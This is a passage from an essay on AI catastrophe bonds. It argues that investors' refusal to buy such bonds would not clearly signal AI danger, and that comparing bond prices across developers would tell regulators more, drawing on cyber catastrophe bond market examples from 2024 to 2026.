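Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors can refuse for other reasons. Suppose a developer estimates the expected loss at 2% and offers investors 12%. One investor thinks the expected loss is 4% and wants five times that, or 20%. Another agrees with the 2% estimate but also wants 20%, ten times the expected loss, because the bond is new, hard to resell and likely to fall in value along with AI shares. Both refuse, and the developer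 cannot tell from the unsold bond which of them is typical. Beazley's 2024 bonds paid 10.5 to 11.3 times the expected loss, so a multiple of ten is plausible.

Investor demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the risk. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*, a study based on interviews with nearly half of the market, conducted before the first cyber bonds, notes that such investments go in and out of fashion with broader market trends. Sponsors' needs also change with the price of ordinary reinsurance. By September 2026, no insurer had sold a widely tradable cyber bond that year, because ordinary reinsurance was cheaper, according to an analyst at the cyber modeling company CyberCube in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). She said investors wanted more bonds than were available. Beazley returned to the market in November, seeking at least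 $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

Regulators would learn more from comparing developers' bond prices than from the price of a single bond. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, size and length, and investors demanded 10% from one and 16% from the other, novelty and fear of a market crash could not easily explain the gap. Investors would probably consider the second developer riskier, though they might just be copying the index.

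No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by early December 2026, and in September the CyberCube analyst still described new bond structures for AI risk as a future development. Nobody has therefore tested whether investors would buy one. If regulators required the bonds for a license before testing this, a developer might have to stop training because investors wouldn't buy its bonds, either because they thought its models were dangerous or because they already owned too many technology shares.
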